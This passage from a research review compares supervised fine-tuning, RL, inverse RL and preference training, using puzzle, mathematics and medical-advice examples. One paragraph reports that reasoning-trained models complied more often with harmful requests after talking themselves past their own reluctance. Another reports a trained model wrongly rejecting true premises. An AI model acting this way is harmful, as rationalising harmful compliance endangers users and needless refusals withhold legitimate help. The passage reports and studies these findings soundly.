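Lin, Sang and colleagues blame the demonstrations. The instructions were identical in every example, so a model could reach a low loss without using them. To fix this, they named the four moves with random words that differed in each example, and defined each word in the prompt. They also tried adding written-out reasoning (chain of thought) to the demonstrations. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

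| Training | Sokoban, unchanged (%) | Sokoban, moves named by arbitrary symbols (%) | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes (%) | Cards, face cards count as 5 (%) | Cards, numbers from 14 to 19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 2 |
| Answers only, varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 71 | 3 |
| Written reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 90 | 80 |
| Written reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 100 | 40 | 93 | 84 |
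| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 | 80 | 69 |

Varying the instructions in the training data raised success with arbitrary symbols from 0% to 84%, with the same loss function and no RL. This is strong evidence that the data caused the original failure.

In Sokoban, training on examples that never varied destroyed a sensitivity the model already had. Demonstrations in which every patient is otherwise healthy might likewise teach a model to ignore the medical history. This makes the earlier calculation about two kinds of medical writer, in which demonstrations about patients with healthy kidneys left the odds unchanged, look optimistic.

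The equivalent of varied instructions would be varied patients, with expert answers that change when the patient's history does. This would probably be harder to learn from, because the Sokoban prompt states which word means "up", whereas a patient's history mixes a few relevant facts with many irrelevant ones.

### Reasoning written into the demonstrations

Varying the instructions didn't help with harder problems. On the larger Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9%. Adding written reasoning did help, most of all in the card game with numbers that weren't in the training data, where success rose from 2% to 80%. Together, the two changes matched or beat RL on nearly every test. The exception was a five-card version, where Llama solved 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

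This result depends partly on RL. The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with RL on each game, and they kept only its correct solutions. SFT therefore passed on a procedure learned through RL. Imitation still succeeded, since the student learned to solve problems that its demonstrations didn't cover. The comparison with RL itself is less secure because the RL baseline was weak, with Llama solving only 43% of even the unchanged Sokoban puzzles after RL. For every method, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

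It isn't obvious what a model takes from written reasoning. It could learn facts about the subject, or it could learn habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tried to separate these by training the same base models on four sets of about 20,000 examples. One set had mathematics problems with long reasoning that included false starts and checks. Another kept only the tidy solutions from the end of the same answers. A third paired the same problems with human-written solutions of mixed quality. The last was Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, with long reasoning. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model:

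| Training data | Competition mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics, tidy solutions only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Countdown teaches no physics or chemistry, but it raised the science score by almost 9 points, though by only 2 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Ren and colleagues conclude that habits such as backtracking and checking carry over to other subjects. The human solutions lowered all three scores, so anyone who tested SFT on that set alone would have concluded that it doesn't generalize.

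Length alone doesn't explain the gains from long reasoning. A defender of the form view could reply that long reasoning is also a format, like the worked steps in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, and this is partly right. But early in training, the models wrote very long answers that kept exploring dead ends, and their scores were low. Later the answers became shorter and more accurate. If the models had been copying only the look of long reasoning, the longest answers should have done no worse than the shorter ones. Yu and colleagues likewise cite research in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls.

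### Training time and the base model

When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model for one pass over the long-reasoning mathematics set, it got much better at mathematics, gained little in coding and science, and got worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, many of its scores outside mathematics first dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Researchers who stopped training early may have measured the scores during the dip and been misled by them.

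Repetition also mattered more than variety. With the same number of updates and examples per update, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Very aggressive training eventually made the model worse, even in mathematics.

This might explain part of the disagreement with *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, where training on up to 2,500 examples worked no better than training on ten, and long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 made poor training data. Ren and colleagues got good results from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, though they used a different base model and many more examples. The earlier experiment would have to be run for longer to find out whether its training had stopped in the dip.

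The strength of the base model limited how much this helped. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of four sizes the same data and training. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across most subjects, and the 8- and 4-billion models improved less. The 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. It picked up the wordiness of the reasoning, and its answers stayed long. Size wasn't the only factor, since Countdown barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but was weaker to begin with.

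The form view and the substance view can both be right about different models, because the same demonstrations taught a weak model mostly form and a strong one something more useful. For medicine, a negative result from a small base model would therefore be weak evidence about a large one.

### Matching the number of answers

Comparisons between SFT and RL often give the two methods different amounts of data. RL typically samples several answers to each problem, while an SFT set may contain only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks from other areas. RL raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse elsewhere.

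The base model generalized better after training on answers from its own RL-trained version than on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% from the RL-trained version and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from answers close to its own way of writing, but that some variety still helps.

They then matched the amount of data. RL had used eight answers per problem, which included about 39,000 correct answers in total. SFT on the same number of correct answers came close to RL on the other benchmarks. When they added about 98,000 wrong answers to match the total number RL had used, SFT equalled or beat RL, perhaps because many steps in the wrong answers were still sound. SFT on a 90/10 mixture of the two sources at this larger scale did better than RL.

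Hou and colleagues think the extra answers helped by including rarer ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in the training answers, which produced a list of 138. Larger training sets covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new questions. They also prove a related result for a much simplified one-layer network. SFT on this network generalizes to solution methods that are common enough in the training data, but when a question can only be solved by a very rare method, the trained network gives the right answer with a probability of at most one half. If real models behave similarly, a model learning to give a warning that applies to few patients would need far more demonstrations of it than a sample of ordinary consultations would contain.

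Part of the gap between SFT and RL in this experiment may come from differences in form. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so a score of 1.1% probably means that the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from most of the model's responses. This benchmark accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

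Research on models that read images still reports that SFT generalizes less well than RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts this gap but also proposes to narrow it by choosing better training data.

These replies refute the claim that SFT can only memorize. They don't show that SFT is generally as good as RL, partly because their most effective demonstrations came largely from models that had been trained with RL. When Ren and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using the same problems and the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. However, the methods used different amounts of computation, and the researchers warn against drawing a general conclusion.

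### Advice without an answer key

The implications of these results for the kidney patient are less clear. In the card game, a model that has learned to try a combination, check it and go back can add up the numbers to check whether they make 24. A model comparing ibuprofen with paracetamol can also list considerations and review them, but it can't calculate whether it has given the risk to the kidneys the right weight against the pain.

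Lin, Sang and colleagues also used automatic checking to filter their training data, discarding every reasoning example with a wrong final answer. Ren and colleagues did the same for their long-reasoning mathematics set. No program can filter medical advice this way. A clinician would have to read each answer, and another clinician might disagree.

Some medical reasoning resembles these puzzles. It takes a few steps to work out that an eGFR of 38 means reduced kidney function, or that ibuprofen is risky for someone who takes lisinopril and is dehydrated, and each step is right or wrong. Demonstrations that show these steps for varied patients could plausibly teach a strong base model to reason the same way about drugs the demonstrations never mention. The experiments on news events and written reasoning support this possibility.

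These results don't extend to cases where all the relevant facts are known and the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each one. Suppose paracetamol has failed, the patient can't sleep for pain, and their kidney disease is mild and stable. A short course of ibuprofen with monitoring might or might not be reasonable. A model could identify every consideration correctly and still prefer the answer that most clinicians would reject. None of these experiments tests for this, because in each one the model has to produce a correct answer, not choose between two defensible ones.

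Some evidence suggests that a model can give better open-ended answers than another model yet be worse at checkable problems. Ren and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to general requests. The 14-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.53. Training on long reasoning raised this to 1.42, but training on the tidy solutions alone raised it to 2.11, although that model was much worse at mathematics and science. A reward model only approximates human ratings, and it may give tidy writing higher scores.

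Such a bias can be very large. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, GPT-4o compared two models' answers to school mathematics problems. The model trained on LIMA's general answers got 14.7% of the problems right, and the one trained on mathematics got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's only 0.24%. An answer key showed that GPT-4o was wrong, but medical advice may have no such key, so a judge who prefers the better-sounding answer could go uncorrected.

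After training on long reasoning, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested also complied with harmful requests more often, a change that the mathematics scores didn't measure. In one example, the base model refused, while the trained model began with warnings, reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and then gave harmful details. An automated search found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses after training on long reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training on the tidy solutions and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own reluctance as one. A medical model with the same habit might reason at length about a kidney patient's pain and justify leaving out the warning.

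## The view that reasons need comparisons or explanations

The experiments with puzzles and mathematics show that better demonstrations can fix many failures of imitation. Supporters of the comparison view expect some failures to remain even with unlimited good answers, because good answers alone leave out information the model needs. Practitioners often assign demonstrations and comparisons different roles. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that SFT teaches form, while preference training teaches taste.

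The case for this view is that demonstrations may not show whether a common answer is also a good one, what an expert knew when writing an answer, or which rule the expert was following.

### Common answers and better answers

Suppose many clinicians reply to the same kidney patient. 60% of them write answer A, which tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol. The other 40% write answer B, which gives the same advice and adds that some cold remedies also contain ibuprofen. B takes longer to write, so busy clinicians often leave the addition out. When raters see both answers, 80% of them prefer B. (All these numbers are invented.)

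If a model gives A a probability of $p$ and B a probability of $1-p$, its average SFT loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A model that matched the raters' preference by giving B 60% would have a loss of 0.75, so training would push it back towards A. The perfect imitator therefore ranks A first. More demonstrations would only make its estimate of the 60% more precise, because the raters' 80% doesn't appear in the loss.

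Another problem is that log-probability measures how likely a particular text is, not how common its advice is. Suppose instead that 60% of clinicians give B's advice, split evenly among 30 wordings, and 40% give A's advice, split evenly among 10. Each wording of B then has a probability of 2%, and each wording of A has 4%. The imitator would score every wording of A above every wording of B, even though more clinicians give B's advice.

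This argument is strongest for choices between acceptable answers. If hardly any clinician would recommend ibuprofen to this patient, that answer's low frequency correctly reflects its low quality. But frequency is an unreliable guide to quality when experts save time, follow local habit or leave out something they would add if asked.

### What the expert had seen

An online essay, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, makes a different objection. (Behaviour cloning is another name for plain imitation.) An expert often knows something that isn't in the text. If $z$ stands for that knowledge, a perfect imitator that sees only the question $x$ gives an answer $y$ the probability

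$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Sampling from this is the same as guessing a value of $z$ and then answering as confidently as an expert who had observed it.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients ask about back pain without mentioning their kidneys, and the clinician has each patient's blood tests on screen. The clinician writes to 900 of them, "Your kidney tests were normal, so a short course of ibuprofen is fine." The clinician tells the other 100 that their kidney function is low and they should avoid ibuprofen. A model that imitates these answers perfectly will tell 90% of patients that their tests were normal without having seen any tests. It will say this just as often to patients with low kidney function. It also won't ask about their kidneys, because the clinician never needed to ask.

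The essay stresses that when this failure occurs, nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed. It also describes the reverse case, in which a model has more information than the expert but leaves it unused to match the expert's worse decision. The essay attributes false statements by GPT-2 and GPT-3 to this mismatch in information, but it reports no experiment that separates this cause from others. Gudibande and colleagues raised a related concern about student models that lack their teacher's general knowledge.

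Developers could fix much of this without comparisons. They could put the blood tests in the prompt, or have clinicians answer from the patient's message alone. Many clinicians would then ask about the kidneys. According to the essay, supplying everything an expert knows is impractical. Still, the objection applies more to answers collected from ordinary practice than to imitation itself.

Comparisons don't automatically solve the problem either. A rater who sees only the question and two answers may prefer the answer that confidently reports a normal test result. To mark that answer down, the rater has to know that the model never saw a test result.

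### Many rules, the same answers

Even when the text contains everything the expert used, several rules may fit the demonstrations equally well. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose among such rules. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a chunk often share some incidental feature, and a model can learn to treat that feature as the cue for the behaviour.

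Murray and colleagues traced several failures of Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. The model sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

Mathematical typesetting was another cue. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Of that dataset's answers, 65% called a Python algebra library, which Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often. It made up the results, and its accuracy fell. In a third test, they gave logic questions the layout of a dataset with one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70%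 shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

They also built a search tool that looks for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately, and they found failures in commercial models too. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Because the tool searches for failures, its hit rates don't show how common failures are in normal use. But when the researchers rephrased the prompts they had found and sampled each version 100 times, the models generally still failed in tens of percent of cases, so the failures didn't depend only on the exact wording.

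These are mostly correlations, but one experiment tested the cause directly. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the premise. The trained model also rejected true premises, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of true-premise and false-premise questions. Removing false-premise questions reduced the unwanted rejections, and so did adding true-premise ones. The models still rejected over 90% of false premises.

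A medical dataset could mislead a model in the same way. If every kidney patient in it came from a specialist clinic and quoted an eGFR, a model might learn to be cautious about ibuprofen only when the question includes laboratory figures. A patient who wrote "my kidneys are bad" would then get the advice meant for the general public.

The lightning-rod experiment also weakens the case for comparisons, because adding more good answers fixed the problem. This agrees with what Lin, Sang and colleagues found when they varied the instructions in Sokoban. But developers have to know which feature to vary. Preference pairs have the same weakness, because a model can learn to prefer length if the careful answer is also the longer one in every pair.

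### Inferring the experts' reasons from their choices

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have a reply to the argument about frequency. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary RL starts with the reward. If this works, demonstrations do contain information about which answers are better, and log-probability is just the wrong way to extract it.

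Suppose that, when answering question $x$, experts would write $y$ with probability $p_0(y \mid x)$ out of habit, and that they then favour answers with a higher reward $r(x,y)$:

$$p_E(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{t}\right)$$

The number $t$ measures how loosely their choices follow the reward. When it is close to zero, they nearly always choose the best answer. Taking the logarithm of $p_E/p_0$ for two answers and subtracting removes the unknown constant, which leaves

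$$\log \frac{p_E(B \mid x)}{p_0(B \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_E(A \mid x)}{p_0(A \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,B) - r(x,A)}{t}$$

Applied to the two answers above, with habit favouring the shorter one, this gives:

| Answer | Habit $p_0$ | Experts $p_E$ | $\log(p_E/p_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the warning about cold remedies | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
| B, with the warning | 20% | 40% | 0.69 |

Experts write B less often than A but twice as often as they would from habit alone, so B has the higher reward, by $0.98t$. This agrees with the raters. But the result depends on $p_0$. If $p_0$ gave the two answers equal probability, the same expert frequencies (60% for A and 40% for B) would give A the higher reward, by $0.41t$.

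The method therefore needs an independent estimate of what experts would write out of habit, and the demonstrations don't provide one. Researchers usually use the base model for this, but it reflects the habits of everyone who writes on the web. The method also assumes that all the experts shared one reward and one value of $t$, that they knew only what is in $x$, and that the raters want what the experts wanted. It also needs accurate probabilities for both answers, which demonstrations can't provide for bad answers that experts never write.

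Some theoretical results seem to show that SFT already does all this. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that the SFT loss is equivalent to a special case of an IRL objective, and they conclude that SFT learns a reward for every token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar proof, which assumes that the training data consists of near-optimal expert answers. In the version by Li and colleagues, each token satisfies

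$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $V$ is the value the model implicitly gives to the text at that point. When we add this up over a complete answer, all the values cancel except the one at the start, which is the same for every answer to the question. The total rewards therefore rank complete answers in the same order as log-probability does, and A still comes first. The proof is correct, but it doesn't answer the argument about frequency.

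Subtracting a reference model does change the ranking. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive a reward from the log-ratio of the trained model to the base model, which matches the formula above with the base model as $p_0$. They also point out that the base model's term is constant during SFT, so it doesn't affect training. The weights are therefore the same, and only the way a score is computed from them differs.

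### Whether the inferred rewards track quality

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) tested inferred rewards on language models with roughly 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They added a term to the SFT loss that ties each token's log-probability to the change in $V$. They then sampled answers from the trained models and checked whether those with a higher inferred reward also did better on each task's usual measure. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

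| Task and measure | Reward inferred by IRL | Reward read from plain SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (word overlap with a reference) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation (overlap with a human translation) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics (correct answer, with calculator) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The IRL rewards contain something that the plain SFT rewards don't. But the two high correlations are with measures of overlap, so they show that the reward favours text resembling the expert's. The correlation with the mathematics score, which depends on being right, is weak. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the mathematics reward is harder to learn because only the final number counts.

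The SFT column may also look worse than it should. Adding the same amount to every token's score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so plain SFT doesn't determine $V$. A reward calculated from $V$ may therefore contain arbitrary offsets.

How the IRL models in this test were trained matters more for the comparison view. They learned from demonstrations mixed with 10% of their own samples, which the method treated as having low reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues found these samples important for consistent correlations across the tasks. So the strongest evidence that demonstrations contain a usable reward comes from a method that also used worse answers, though no human had rated them.

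Li and colleagues used a method closer to plain SFT. They trained four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy of each halfway through training. Their reward for a token was its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. They then used reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more probable. On three sets of prompts, GPT-4o picked the new models' answers over the plain SFT models' answers 55% to 67% of the time.

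Without the halfway copy, the same procedure gave win rates of 40% to 51%, no better than SFT and usually worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to answer length. Every token's log-probability is zero or below, so a reward that adds up these log-probabilities favours short answers. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a related "triviality bias" in rewards based on one model's confidence, and corrects for it by comparing a specialist model with a general one.

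Li and colleagues took a correct solution about overtime pay and changed the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The subtracted reward dropped at the wrong digit and barely moved at most other tokens. A reward based on grounds should behave this way, but this is a single arithmetic example. The demonstrations came partly from other language models, and the judge was GPT-4o, which can rate the better-sounding answer higher even when it is wrong.

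IRL has other attractions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on the errors of plain imitation that grows with the square of the task's length, because an early mistake can lead the model into text that no expert wrote. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward for each step of an expert's written reasoning. Such rewards could help most where no answer key exists, but they still miss whatever the experts didn't write down.

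### Training on the winners

The simplest way to use human ratings is to collect pairs of answers from a model, discard the losers and run SFT on the winners. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove exactly how much this can achieve. Let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to another answer drawn at random from the same model. If the model fits the winners perfectly, its win rate against its former self is

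$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + 2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y\, a(x,y)\big]$$

The variance is over the original model's answers to a question, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over questions. The model gains more when its answers differ more in how much raters like them.

Suppose a model has learned to write A 60% of the time and B 40%. Raters prefer B to A 80% of the time, and two copies of the same answer tie, so $a$ is 0.38 for A and 0.68 for B. The variance of $a$ is 0.0216, so one round of training on winners gives a win rate of 54.3%. It also raises the share of B from 40% to 54.4%, which makes the better answer the more likely one. The win rate is still far below the 68% that the model would get by always writing B.

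Even in the most favourable case, with many different answers and raters who agree on a strict order, the variance can't exceed 1/12, so after one round the model can win at most two thirds of the time. Stricter selection, such as keeping only the best of many samples, can do better. But selection can only choose among answers the model writes. If all its answers to the kidney patient recommend ibuprofen and differ only in warmth, selection will favour the warmer ones.

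The theorem applies when ratings are used only to select among a model's own answers. It doesn't limit SFT on answers by outside experts, because those answers may be better than anything the model would write.

Zhang and Ranganath tested the prediction on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using another trained model as the judge in place of raters. SFT gained about as much as the formula predicted. RLHF can improve much more in theory, but its win rates were between 55% and 70%, depending on the dataset and settings, which was well below the prediction. Replacing its learned reward with the judge's preferences didn't help, so the problem was probably in the optimization. Comparisons may contain more information than current training methods use.

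### Putting the worse answer into the loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the losing answer and trains on the contrast. It uses the same loss as the preference model described earlier, but replaces the score $r$ with the log-ratio from the IRL formula:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

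Here $y_w$ is the answer that raters preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The IRL reply relies on inferring from demonstrations alone that B deserves a higher log-ratio, whereas in DPO the raters supply this information.

DPO still doesn't guarantee the right ranking. In the earlier example, the model gave the ibuprofen answer for the kidney patient a log-probability 8 units higher than the careful answer. Suppose DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, cuts this gap to 3. The loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.47, but the model would still rank the ibuprofen answer first. Zhang and Ranganath add that DPO can improve on every pair in its data while making bad answers outside the data more probable.

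Some methods create the contrast without human ratings by treating the expert's answer as better than the model's own. Li and colleagues tested two of these, SPIN and GSIL, on their four models. The gains were modest: GPT-4o preferred SPIN's answers to those from plain SFT 51% to 59% of the time, and GSIL's 53% to 61% of the time. With these methods, the model learns whatever distinguishes the expert's text from its own, which early in training may be mostly tone. The contrast becomes more useful once the model has copied the tone but still recommends ibuprofen to kidney patients, because the advice is then the main difference left.

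### Adding the reason

A preference pair shows which answer won but not why. A model that sees raters choose the careful answer can't tell from that pair whether they cared about the kidneys, the mention of paracetamol or the lack of small talk. A written reason could settle this. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added such reasons to existing preference pairs. They told a language model which answer had won and had it explain why. They then trained on the DPO loss plus

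$$-\gamma \log \pi_\theta(\text{reason} \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the reason counts and $y_w \succ y_l$ means that $y_w$ won. They report that this needed as little as a third of the data that plain DPO needed. With equal data, it raised the win rate against the SFT model by 8% to 9%. The models also became less wordy and lost less truthfulness than with DPO alone.

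Their mathematical analysis suggests that reasons should help most when the reason strongly predicts the preference and a guess from the two answers alone tends to be biased. The kidney patient's pair fits this well, because the ibuprofen answer's warmth could bias a guess toward it, while a reason that mentioned the kidneys would favor the other answer. But the reasons they used came from a model that had already been given the verdict, so they may be plausible stories rather than the raters' actual reasons.

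In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs of answers. For each pair, human annotators had recorded which answer they preferred, by how much, and why. The researchers scored the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to pick the better of two answers. One version learned to write the annotators' justification and then name the preferred answer, which amounts to training on critiques of the two answers.

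| Training | Overall (%) | Difficult chat (%) | Mathematics and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model as judge) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Standard preference model | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

The model trained on the justifications improved on the starting model, but the one trained only on the verdicts did better overall, and a standard preference model did better still. The best version also used separate helpfulness ratings and reached 94.1%. The model trained on justifications led by about two points on difficult chat, where both answers are reasonable and one is better. This category is the nearest to medical advice, but the lead is small.

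The two experiments aren't in direct conflict. Just and colleagues added reasons to a loss that already contrasted the two answers, whereas NVIDIA's justification model was trained with plain SFT on the text of the reasons. Plain SFT brings back the original problem, because explanations are also demonstrations. A model can learn to imitate their balanced tone and their mentions of accuracy and completeness without learning to base its verdict on the reasons it gives. For example, it might write that the careful answer is better because of the patient's kidneys, and write the same sentence about a patient whose kidneys are normal.

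## Whether a model trained on good answers ranks unseen answers as people do

A model that writes convincing explanations may still prefer the wrong answer, so researchers also measure its ranking accuracy on pairs of answers it never saw in training. Training on good answers alone should barely improve this accuracy if the comparison view is right, but should raise it if the substance view is right and the demonstrations are rich enough. Most experiments so far fit the comparison view better, but they are weaker evidence than they appear from the raw numbers, because the results depend heavily on how researchers get a score out of the model.

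### Four ways to get a ranking

The most direct score is the total log-probability of an answer, which adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. It measures how likely the model is to write exactly that text. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers tend to lose. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average, which removes most of this penalty. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the same average on a different scale, with lower values for more probable text.)

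The third score is the log-ratio from the IRL formula, which is the answer's total log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its total under the base model. This discounts phrases that were already common before fine-tuning. Researchers can also show the model the question with both answers and ask which is better, instead of using probabilities.

These methods can disagree about the same pair. In this invented example, the second answer is twice as long as the first:

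| Answer | Tokens | Average per token | Total | Total under the base model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | −1.2 | −48 | −52 | 4 |
| Second | 80 | −1.0 | −80 | −88 | 8 |

The first answer has the higher total, while the second has the higher average and the higher log-ratio. The second answer's log-ratio is higher only because that answer has twice as many tokens. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability of both answers by 0.1 per token, perhaps because both have an expert's tone.

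An answer's total log-probability best reflects what the model will write, since there is no clear way to generate text from averaged ones. But the average is often better for comparing answers of different lengths. Askell and colleagues summed log-probabilities in training and averaged them in testing, and they report that averaging made comparisons significantly more accurate when lengths differed.

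Asking the model which answer is better tests a somewhat different ability. A model might pick the better answer when asked to judge, yet give it a lower probability than the worse one. It might also judge badly for reasons unrelated to medicine. The order of the two answers can affect its verdict, and a model fine-tuned only to answer patients may have become worse at following an instruction to judge, much as the Sokoban models stopped following instructions that renamed the moves.

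### Summaries and computer code

In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared imitation with preference models across nine tasks and a wide range of model sizes. For each task, they used pairs of texts, one better and one worse. They trained the imitation model on only the better texts and the preference model on both, and tested both models on new pairs or new samples.

In three of the tasks, answers were ranked by quality, with no single correct one. One task used the pairs of article summaries described earlier. Another was to pick the most sensible continuation of an event, and the third was to judge which of two similar situations was more pleasant for the person in it. Preference models did far better than models trained by imitation on the summaries and clearly better on the other two tasks. Their advantage tended to grow with model size.

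The other six tasks had right or wrong answers, and the two methods performed about equally on them. For the coding task, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests. They had models write new versions of each function and ran the tests to separate correct versions from incorrect ones. They trained the imitation model only on the correct versions. To compare the methods, they had each model rank 100 new attempts at a function and checked whether the top-ranked attempt worked. The imitation model, which ranked attempts by average log-probability, did about as well as the preference model.

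Askell and colleagues find the difference fairly intuitive. To learn a ranking by imitation, a model must either train on only the very best examples, which leaves little data, or imitate many mediocre ones. The better summary in a pair may still be poor, whereas a function that passes its tests is a good example whatever it was paired with.

The equal results on right-or-wrong tasks are less encouraging for imitation than they look. Four of the six tasks asked for a moral verdict, and their "good" text was a situation followed by the correct label. Imitation training therefore included bad actions labelled as bad, which an expert's good answers would leave out. The coding task doesn't have this problem, but the models had already been trained on a great deal of Python. Askell and colleagues suggest that this gave imitation an unusually strong start. They contrast it with research on mathematics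 problems, where a model that learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones did better when trained on far less data.

Medical advice contains both kinds of choice. Recommending ibuprofen to a patient with advanced kidney disease is close to a plain error, and a base model that has read enough medicine might learn to rank it low from good answers alone. Deciding whether to add a warning about cold remedies is more like choosing between two summaries, and this experiment suggests that a model trained by imitation would have more trouble with it.

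### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy for open models ranging from the small GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets and scored the answers by both total and average log-probability. One family of models can be compared across training stages, because it includes a base model (Llama 2), a version after SFT (Tülu 2), and that SFT version after further DPO training on comparisons.

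| Pairs and score | Llama 2 base (%) | After SFT (%) | After SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers compared by crowd workers, average | 52.1 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| The same pairs, total | 46.3 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Reddit answers ranked by votes, average | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| The same pairs, total | 23.8 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Answers compared by several raters, average | 53.0 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
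| The same pairs, total | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic pairs, average | 93.6 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| The same pairs, total | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

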